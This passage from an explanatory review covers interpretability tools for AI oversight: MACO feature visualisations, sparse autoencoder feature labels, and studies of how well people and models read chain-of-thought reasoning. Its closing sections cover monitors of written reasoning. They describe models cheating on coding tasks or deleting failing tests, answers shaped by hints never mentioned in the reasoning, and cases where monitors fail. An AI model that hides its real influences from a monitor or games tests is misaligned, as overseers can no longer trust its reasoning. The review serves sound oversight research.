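Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. Because the magnitudes never change, the image can't end up with more fine detail than an average photo. The process needs no penalty, and it uses two random changes at each step (cropping and added noise) instead of the dozen or so in the older recipe.

To test MACO, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and used a version of the covered-photo task. One group saw pictures made with the 2017 recipe, two saw MACO pictures (one with a mask that faded out the less important areas, one without), and a control group saw none. Each person answered 57 questions about three networks. The researchers excluded 17 people who had scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 in the analysis. Some of those excluded may have misunderstood the task, but removing people for low scores tends to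 raise the averages.

Fel and colleagues found that people who saw MACO pictures did significantly better than people who saw the older pictures or none at all. The older pictures gave no significant benefit over seeing no pictures. The larger of the two MACO gains over the control group was 0.92 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.5. Someone who would otherwise score 60% would score about 79%.

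The researchers found a flaw in the study's design during a pilot with 42 people. They had placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and people who saw no pictures were still right in 83% of the trials. The units came from the network's output layer, where each one stands for a named class such as peacock or broccoli. Photos that activate such a unit usually show the object clearly, and the square that reduced the activation least often landed on the background. People could therefore tell without the pictures that covering the object would matter more.

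The control group in the pilot scored 83% without the pictures, so even perfect pictures could have added only 17 points. Without that group, a score of 85% or 90% would have looked impressive, although nearly all of it would have come from common sense. For the main study, the researchers moved the less harmful square onto another object in the photo, or onto a different part of the same object. The 2021 experiment had used the original placement on units inside the network, and its control group scored only 60%, so how well people do without the pictures depends on the units as well as the procedure.

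The choice of output units also limits what the study shows about oversight. An overseer doesn't need a picture to know what the peacock unit stands for, because it already has a name. The harder cases are the unnamed units in the middle of the network, and the study didn't include any. It also had no group that saw real photos, the simple alternative that did so well in 2020, so it does not show whether MACO would have beaten them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network has learned to rely on an unnatural pattern, a method that makes everything look natural might hide it.

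### Whether single units are the right thing to picture

All of these studies treat the single unit as the natural thing to explain. But a network could represent "dog" as a pattern of activity across hundreds of units, each of which also helps represent other things. A picture of any one unit would then show little about how the network represents "dog", even if the picture were improved.

In their 2023 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing out that people do better than chance when they study single units, so the approach is not "entirely misguided". They accept that this doesn't rule out other ways of representing features. If a unit took part in representing dogs along with several other things, people would still beat chance, because photos of dogs would activate it more than most photos do. The steep drop in accuracy on harder questions fits this possibility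 at least as well as it fits one clear feature per unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also can't rule out that a better method of explanation would show that these units are easy to understand, but they note that they used the two most common methods.

### Amplifying and suppressing a feature

Sparse autoencoders offer one way to look beyond single units, because each feature they find can correspond to a pattern across many units. Researchers usually explain these features with the photos that activate them most, but those photos can leave it unclear which property a feature detects. For example, two features may be active on the same photos of speckled birds, with one detecting whether there are speckles and the other how dense they are.

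Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show the reader what changes when they turn a feature up or down. Their method starts with a real photo, which a vision model divides into patches and represents as one vector h per patch. The autoencoder gives the feature's activation z in that patch and a direction w that the feature adds to the vector. The researchers multiply the activation by a number γ, which changes the vector to:

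h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

The factor γ multiplies the feature's contribution, so 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. This scaling applies only to the patches where the feature is most active. A separate network then turns the edited vectors back into an image. In one example, the photos suggested that a feature was related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been related to the tail's position or to whether the bird was flying. Increasing γ made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature was related to colour.

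The test used a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the reader instead of a person. It was given two similar photos and had to pick the one that activated a feature more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy on features from the vision model DINOv3, for two sets of bird photos, one set of car photos, and ImageNet, a general-purpose collection.

| What the language model saw | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
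|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the feature | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Photos with high activation | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High-activation photos and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activation photos | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| High- and low-activation photos and edited images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

When the model already had both high- and low-activation photos, the edited images raised its accuracy by one to two points on birds and cars and lowered it slightly on ImageNet. With a second vision model, all four scores rose, by between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Adding low-activation photos to high-activation ones helped much more, raising accuracy by six or seven points on birds and cars in the table. People in the 2020 experiments also tended to do better when they saw both weak and strong examples. Photos that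 don't activate a feature are easy to add to a display for overseers, and are probably the first addition to make.

The edited images can also be unfaithful, because an image that is supposed to show more of a feature may contain less of it. Gu and colleagues checked whether their edits changed the target feature in the intended direction. For single features of the kind in the table, the edits did so only 64.4% of the time, while random changes would presumably do so about half the time. The rate was 87.0% for features that summarise the whole image, which the researchers changed by editing many patch features together, but the accuracy test did not include those features.

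## Text labels for features inside language models

One layer of a language model can have tens of thousands of sparse autoencoder features. Nobody can study examples for all of them, so overseers usually get a short text label for each one, such as "references to naval ships". Another language model normally writes these labels. They are much quicker to read than pictures or example texts, but they can leave out much of what a feature does or describe it wrongly.

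### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector x of perhaps a few thousand numbers, but it probably keeps track of far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it manages this by giving each concept a direction in the space of vectors instead of a unit of its own. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which has two parts:

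1. The encoder turns the vector into a much longer list of activations, one per feature: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc). The function f sets most of them to zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the numbers in W and b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a number λ, which penalizes the use of many features at once. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the strongest few activations.

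Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild x with activations of 3 and 4, and the third can do it alone with an activation of 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they match concepts people would recognise.

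### How a language model writes and scores a label

Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure to label features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and score the labels. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description based on up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature (give it an activation above zero). Half of these passages did, at varying strengths, and half were random passages that did not. The label's score was the accuracy of the predictions. Guessing would score 50%, and the average for a fully trained autoencoder was 90%.

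Because this test uses random passages, a label that is too broad can still score well. If a feature fires only on mentions of watermelons, the label "fruit" will score almost as well as "watermelon", because few random passages mention any fruit.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label that is too broad. GPT-5 labelled one feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs did not activate it. The feature responded to film titles containing "Hates". Since "Hates" is such a verb, the label probably fitted the examples GPT-5 had seen.

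### Three questions about a label

An overseer who relies on a label needs to know three things:

- Does the feature fire only on the content that the label names?
- Does it fire on all of that content?
- Does it affect the model's output?

A hypothetical feature is labelled "requests for help with tax fraud". The ten texts that activate it most are all such requests, so the label looks right. An overseer then checks 1,000 messages, 100 of which ask for help with tax fraud. The feature activates on 30 of those 100 and on none of the other 900.

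When the feature fires, the overseer can be confident that the message is about tax fraud, but she learns very little when it doesn't fire. Of the 970 messages on which it doesn't fire, 70 are about tax fraud, so the probability of tax fraud drops only from 10% to 7.2%. If the feature had fired on 95 of the 100 requests about tax fraud, the probability would have dropped to 0.6% when it didn't fire.

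The usual score would hide this problem. All 50 passages that activate the feature fit the label. Of the 50 that don't activate it, three or four would be about tax fraud, and the reader would wrongly expect those to activate it. The label would still score about 96%, or higher if requests for tax fraud were rarer.

A feature that fired on all 100 requests might still have no influence on the model's replies, because its refusals might depend on other features. Checking this requires a counterfactual test, such as setting the feature to zero and seeing whether the replies change.

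### Features that miss what they seem to detect

Training can produce features that fail to activate on relevant content. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. On a text about algebra, training penalizes activating both features more than activating one, so the mathematics feature may stop activating whenever the algebra feature does. Researchers call this feature absorption. An overseer who watches only the mathematics feature would miss the algebra.

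In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on relevant texts. They took 15 passages that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so a bad label could not lower the sensitivity score.

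Most features fired on most of the new passages. In an autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had a label score of at least 90%. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The hypothetical tax fraud feature would therefore be unusual, but an overseer could not identify it from its label score, because label scores were only weakly correlated with sensitivity (0.24). Features in larger autoencoders were also less sensitive on average. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

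A feature might fail to activate on a new passage because GPT-4.1-mini wrote a poor imitation of the originals. To check this, annotators compared passages with the originals without knowing the source of each passage. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real passages that did activate it. Some annotators had helped write the paper, but hiding the sources should have limited any bias.

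The study probably overstates how well the labels would work for oversight. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired rarely or needed a long context, which excluded 79% of features in the largest autoencoders. An overseer looking for rare and dangerous behaviour may need those features. The new passages also closely resembled the originals, but a label may cover much more than the examples it was based on.

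In a harder test by He and colleagues, a language model wrote ten sentences from the label alone. A sentence succeeded if it activated the feature to at least half the feature's highest recorded level. Sentences written from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, succeeded 16% to 38% of the time across six layers of three models. Those written from the best method's labels succeeded 27% to 58% of the time. Unrelated sentences hardly activated the features, so even the Neuronpedia labels contained information about them. Some failures may be sentences that activated the feature weakly, which Tian and colleagues would have counted as successes.

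*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features were known. Among learned features whose directions closely matched a true one, 9% never fired when the true feature was present in a well-trained autoencoder, compared with 77% in a deliberately degraded one.

### How well people predict from labels

Most tests of labels use language models as readers. A study by He and colleagues, which examined their own method for writing labels, also used three people. The method trains a language model to propose several labels for a feature, has another model write texts to fit each label, and rewards the labels whose texts activate the feature most.

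The three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they saw its label and two texts on similar subjects, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and chose the text they thought activated it. Guessing would get 25 right on average.

| Source of the labels | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer (the researchers' own method) | 43.67 |
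| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini | 31.00 |

People clearly learn something from a good label. Annotators were 87% accurate with the best labels and 62% accurate with the default ones, only 12 points above chance. The ranking is less certain, because the top two methods differed by three features, which could easily be luck. The researchers hid which method had written each label, but they did not report a group that saw the texts without labels. In the picture experiments, people without examples sometimes did much better than chance, so part of these scores may come from clues in the texts. The annotators also knew that one of the two texts activated the feature, which an overseer reading a single message would not know.

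A second test produced a similar score with medical experts. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that a medical search engine uses to match questions with passages. Five experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage, and rated how likely the feature was to fire on it. The feature fired in 15 of the 30 cases, so guessing would be right half the time. The experts' average rating correctly predicted whether the feature fired in 27 cases. In the other three, the feature fired when the average rating predicted it wouldn't.

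This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and an average of five opinions is usually more accurate than one person's. The autoencoder also worked on a summary of a whole passage rather than on a model's layers as it writes an answer.

Language models did much worse on a broader set of features from the same autoencoder. The correlation between their predictions and what the features did was 0.44 on the original collection of texts and 0.23 to 0.33 on five new ones. The experts' correlation was 0.81, and guessing would give 0. The experts saw only features that were easy to interpret, so these figures don't show that people are better than language models at predicting what features do.

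### Whether the features belong to the model

A label can accurately describe when a feature fires even if the feature is not a natural part of the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether label scores could be used to detect such features by training autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. The version that came closest to normal let each feature's direction turn by at most 37 degrees from a random starting point. Its labels scored 87%, compared with 90% for fully trained autoencoders. This version also did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on a test of editing facts inside the model (0.73 against 0.72).

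A high label score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. However, this version was less random than it sounds. The encoder could learn freely, and a turn of 37 degrees leaves plenty of room for learning, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training seems to find something, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how much.

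Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a case against using them.

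If features are real parts of a model, autoencoders trained on that model from different random starting points should find the same ones. Delisle and Tan (2026) tested this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* by training several autoencoders this way. In GPT-2, a small, older model, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions did not reappear in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

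The main cause was a single direction that accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Each run rebuilt this direction from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across all features, the share was still only 44–68%. An overseer's list of labels therefore depends partly on which training run produced it.

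### Whether a feature affects the output

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones fire when it occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether this method predicts the effect of removing a feature. They used four models and eleven tasks, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In that example, removing the feature that ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose the example after seeing their results, but the overall figures show the same pattern.

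They compared two ways of predicting the effect. One fits a straight line between a feature's activation and the model's output across many prompts. The other uses the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each direction. If a feature has activation z and direction d, and F is the log-probability of the answer, removing the feature should change F by about:

−z(d · ∇F)

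For example, if z is 2 and F rises by 0.1 for each unit along d, removing the feature should lower F by about 0.2. The researchers add up these estimates over all tokens where the feature fires.

When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. The activation-based method was right in 17% to 35% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly because it used only the last token and predicted no change when a feature didn't fire there, which counted as wrong. The low score therefore doesn't mean that activations usually point in the wrong direction. The gradient, however, became unreliable for most features when the researchers pushed them to five times their highest observed activation.

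This experiment tested numerical scores, not text labels, but labels usually come from the same kind of evidence. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes the feature's input, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature's input and its effect on later computation can differ. The same difference appeared in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), where several AI agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features could reliably steer the model's output.

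He and colleagues tested labels against outputs more directly. They amplified a feature while a model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the first feature's label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 57% to 69% on five of the six layers, so they often described the feature's effect, but they scored 33% on the sixth. The test used artificially strong activations, so it doesn't show how much the features matter in normal use.

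### Where labels are useful

Labels are most useful for deciding what to investigate. Guo and colleagues still recommend activation-based scores for finding candidate features, as long as what those features do is tested separately. An overseer can search thousands of labels in seconds, as auditors of AI models sometimes do, and then run a counterfactual test on the few features whose labels look relevant.

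Bouchacourt and Brison show how feature labels can explain a mistake. They asked their search engine which laboratory tests newborns on retinoid drugs need, and how often. It ranked a passage about acne patients 4th and the passage with the answer 23rd. The features labeled "laboratory" and "surveillance" fired on the acne passage but not on the correct one, which listed blood tests every three months without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The features' activations determine the ranking in this system, so they certainly affected the result. Because the features were labeled, it was possible to see that they had missed content their labels seemed to cover.

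There is also evidence that features can affect behaviour in the way their labels suggest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road scenes to add stop signs or pedestrians, or to turn green lights red, and found the features that responded most. When they turned up those features directly, the car's braking tended to change in the expected way. They tested only the most responsive features, so the result shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

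## Reading a model's written reasoning

A model writes its reasoning in ordinary language, so people can read it without the pictures and labels they need to understand a network's numbers. They search it for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a test, and they follow it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Following it only works if readers can tell which sentences mattered, and when researchers tested this, people did little better than guessing.

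### Removing one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used a counterfactual test to find out which sentences influence later ones. They delete one sentence, keep the rest, and have the model write a later sentence (the target) again. If the new version differs in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence influenced the target. In symbols, sentence c influences target t if:

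M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

The model runs at temperature 0, so it always picks the most likely next token. Rerunning an unchanged text therefore gives the same sentence, and any difference must come from the deletion. The method can't test the sentence just before the target, because the model writes that sentence again when it is deleted. A second language model rated how similar the old and new targets were. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower out of 10 as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked a sample of 200 by hand and found no mistakes.

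### How people scored

Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each wrote reasoning for 15 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Levy and colleagues turned this reasoning into 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences. Only one of the four changed the target when removed, and readers had to pick it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

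The 80 readers were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They answered 29.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Readers with a technical background did no better than others, and neither did the 68 who already knew about reasoning text. Readers spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and taking longer did not help.

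On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time, the same rate as for the most popular choice across all 50. The paper's abstract gives 42% for these 25 questions, but the results section gives 40%, and 42% isn't a possible score on 25 questions. Ten right answers out of 25 is not clearly better than the six or so expected from guessing. Overseers who all read a text the same way may therefore all be wrong.

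Scores also depended on which model had written the text. Readers were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. With 80 readers, bad luck is unlikely to explain a score that far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something in the Qwen3 texts probably drew people towards the wrong sentences. However, only about 25 questions came from each model, and a different selection could have changed both scores.

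### A filler remark that mattered

In one of the questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers chose between these four earlier sentences:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
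- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, a filler remark with no facts in it. Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", so the remark seems to have affected what kind of sentence came next. Someone looking for the source of the 60 metres would choose B, but deleting B changes little, probably because the original problem still contains the 60 metres.

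A second question, about discounted drinking glasses, has a similar answer. After working out a total of $64, the model writes, "Wait, is that right?" This depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model goes straight on to state the total. Most readers thought it depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price.

Readers did better when one calculation led directly to the next. In a problem about a dance class, most correctly linked "Let me calculate 25% of 16" to "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4."

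### What the low scores show

Changing a sentence in the reasoning does not necessarily change the final answer. Both ways of continuing the sprint problem are sensible and probably lead to 540 metres. Levy and colleagues did not measure whether their deletions changed the final answers. Their instructions asked about the target sentence, but some readers may still have looked for the facts that mattered to the solution, while the answer key also gave credit for noticing what affected the order or wording. Temperature 0 makes this mismatch worse because, when a model is only slightly more likely to write one sentence than another, a tiny influence is enough to replace the target completely.

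Readers could also lose marks because of a known gap in deletion tests, which occurs when a text gives the same fact twice. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence calculates Charleston's flock as four times Seattle's 20. Most readers chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The calculation clearly uses that fact, but the answer key marks these readers wrong because the model repeats the fact just before the target.

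Levy and colleagues go further than their evidence when they describe the poor scores as a fundamental limitation of human readers. The readers had no training on examples with the correct answers, which might have improved their scores. The researchers also chose easy problems so that people could follow them, and both models solved all 15. On harder problems, a model might depend more on the content of what it writes. The researchers also did not try the test on a language model, so it is unclear whether the texts contained enough information for anyone to score well.

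The result still means that an overseer can't assume each sentence in such a text leads to the next. For example, an overseer can't reliably learn why a model started checking its work by reading the text.

### Text that people like

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well 50 people could find mistakes in a model's reasoning, which is a different task from finding out which parts the model relied on. GPT-5 solved the same problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems. The researchers then planted a single error in some of the texts. People preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for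 errors more often, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.

The reasoning text that helps models most can also be the text people rate lowest. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text. Raw text from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. But 100 people who rated the texts for qualities such as how easy they were to follow gave the raw text an average of 3.4 out of 5, while text from a simple algorithm scored between 4.6 and 4.9. The ratings are opinions, not a test of understanding, but they suggest that training for accuracy alone won't make reasoning text easier to read. Summaries also got better ratings than the raw text, but a summary gives an overseer one more view that could be wrong.

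### Steps that change the likely answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step by its effect on the final answer instead of the next sentence. They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, will reach the same answer as the original text. Q(s, a) is that probability once the model has also written a. The researchers estimated each probability by having the model finish the text 50 times.

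One of their texts, about a competition geometry problem, contains two self-checks that look alike. The first mentions a possible error in the problem setup and a decision to check again. It did not change the probability of the model's final answer. The second mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A, where the model had in fact got a sign wrong. This step raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of about 0.42. The wording alone does not clearly show which check mattered, although a reader who worked through the geometry might have spotted the wrong sign.

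Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is confidently above 0.1 or below −0.1. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test set, which a small Qwen3 model wrote, met this definition. Such steps were less common on easy problems like those Levy and colleagues used, but nearly every text on the hardest competition problems had at least one.

A step can have no advantage and still be essential. The formula compares it with what the model would typically have written at that point, which may be the same step in other words. Du and colleagues show how this affects the result. If p is the probability that the model writes step a, then the difference between writing a and writing something else is:

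A(s, a) / (1 − p)

Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time. It reaches its answer in 94% of cases after that step and in 54% after any other. The average before the step is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so the step's advantage is only 0.04, too small to count as consequential. But writing something else would have lowered the probability of reaching that answer by 40 points (0.04 / 0.1 = 0.40). Du and colleagues did not measure this drop in their experiments because it is hard to decide when two steps are the same.

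This also affects Du and colleagues' broader conclusion that some problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". They found that a small model with its longer "thinking" mode on was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its texts, compared with 24% with the mode off. But each of the 50 continuations contains new reasoning, so a high probability at the start may only mean that the model reasons reliably. It doesn't show that the model could have answered without reasoning.

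### Language models as readers

The readers in this experiment were four Qwen language models, not people. Each was given the question, the correct answer, the full text and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. A reader that called no step consequential would be right about 98% of the time, so the researchers ranked the steps by the readers' estimates and calculated precision, the share of top-ranked steps that were consequential. Precision averaged over different cut-offs would be about 0.02 for guessing. The best model scored 0.065 on the main test set and 0.080 on a separate competition.

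Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the answer key is based on a limited number of continuations and therefore contains some errors. To estimate the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, the researchers split the continuations in half and measured how well one half predicted the labels from the other. The ceiling was about 0.6, and the best model scored far below it.

Du and colleagues then trained versions of the same models, called critics, on steps whose advantage they had already measured. The table shows what share of the top 0.5% of steps were consequential. Guessing would give about 2%.

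| Final answer | Test problems | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Same datasets as the training | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Incorrect | A new competition | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct | Same datasets as the training | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct | A new competition | 18–29% | 56% |

The models without this training did poorly on both kinds of text. Of the steps they ranked highest, at most 19% were consequential when the final answer was incorrect and at most 15% when it was correct.

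Since training helped so much on incorrect answers, those texts must contain information that the untrained models missed. But part of the improvement may have come from learning to pick out the step where a small model states its answer. That is often the consequential step when the model gets a problem wrong, and a critic can find it without understanding what went wrong.

The gap on correct answers could mean that the text doesn't show which steps mattered, or that it does and a better reader could find them. The noise ceiling doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it accounts only for errors in the answer key, not for information missing from the text. Larger critics did barely better than small ones, which suggests that the text itself accounts for part of the gap. An overseer would also have a harder task than these readers, who were given the correct answer and could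 see whether the model had reached it.

### Whether the answer uses the stated steps

A model's written steps may affect its answer even if readers can't tell which steps matter. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this inside the model, without any readers. Their problems are chains of made-up facts. In an invented example, the prompt says that Zorn's teacher is Tavi, Tavi's teacher is Relk, and Dulo's teacher is Senk, then asks for the teacher of Zorn's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Tavi" and then answers "Relk". The researchers run the model on a changed prompt that makes it write "Step 1: Dulo", record its activations at "Dulo", and copy them into the original run in place of those for "Tavi". If the answer changes to "Senk", the model must have used what it wrote in step 1.

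Copying activations into a stated step of Qwen3-4B's reasoning changed its answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were copied to a random position. Replacing the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in 83% of cases, so the stated steps had nearly as much effect as the facts behind them. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps less. Its answer changed to the predicted one in 68.4% of cases when the chain had two links and in 29.7% when it had six.

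The researchers also tried the usual method of editing the word in the text and letting the model continue. This changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 88.2% of cases, and they conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. The gap was largest on the shortest chains, at 20 points. Some of it may come from the copying method, because an edited word affects every layer of the network, while the researchers changed the activations at only one layer. Even replacing the original fact worked in just 83% of cases, less often than text editing.

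These problems are a favourable case, because the instructions tell the model to write down every step and it cannot have memorised made-up facts. They still show that reasoning text can be part of the calculation rather than only a description of it. Levy and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a model can use the numbers it has written down while its next sentence also depends on a phrase like "Okay, let's see", which readers ignore.

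### Reasoning text as evidence of misbehaviour

An overseer can look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning without knowing how every sentence affects the next. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test, the overseer can act on that statement alone. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which language models read other models' reasoning and caught them cheating on coding tasks with high reliability.

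The main argument for trusting monitors that read a model's reasoning comes from Emmons and colleagues (2025). In most known failures, a hint or bias affected a model's answer but the model did not mention it. Emmons and colleagues point out that the models in those experiments could have answered without writing anything, so the text may only have justified an answer they already had. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to write down the reasoning it actually uses, where a monitor can see it. Emmons and colleagues tested tasks of this kind, and their monitors caught nearly everything.

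There is evidence that models write justifications for answers they have already settled on. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 online posts whose authors, according to most commenters, had behaved badly. In 37 cases, the model said that the author was not in the wrong. When the prompt added that an expert thought so too, this rose to 95, and the share of reasoning texts with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%. The expert's opinion had largely decided the answer before the reasoning began. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that cutting the text off at a step that seemed to come after the model had settled on an answer was less likely to harm the answer than cutting it off at a comparable step elsewhere. On some harder tasks, the model's answer does change along the way, so the paper does not conclude that long reasoning is useless.

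Bürger and colleagues accept that necessary reasoning is harder to fake, but show that a model might need to write down its working for one part of a task while something else influences the answer without appearing in the text. For example, a model diagnosing a patient may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into other units, but take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step.

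They tested this by removing one fact about the patient at a time. Let p₁ be the probability of the correct diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the probability without it. The smallest possible share of correct answers that the fact influenced is then:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, the patient's sex influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. Faithful written reasoning should mention that influence at least as often. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. Even in those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on a difficult diagnosis task, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence, according to a language model that read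 it.

Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when the behaviour takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, as long as the model writes legibly and has not learned to control what it reveals. They have not yet tested this. If they are right, a monitor has a much better chance of catching an elaborate plan than a slight bias.

Researchers measure the accuracy of a model's written reasoning separately from the usefulness of a monitor that reads it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures accuracy by how much the reasoning helps a reader predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, and usefulness by whether a monitor can tell that something has influenced the answer.

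Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example of each without the other. In a study of software security flaws, they found signs inside the models that the relevant information was present and affected the output. But a monitor that read the reasoning did no better than always giving the most common answer, even though it had the correct answer for comparison. In a study of factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change. A monitor can therefore be worth using before anyone understands how the model works, provided that its developers have tested it on known cases of the behaviour it is meant to catch.

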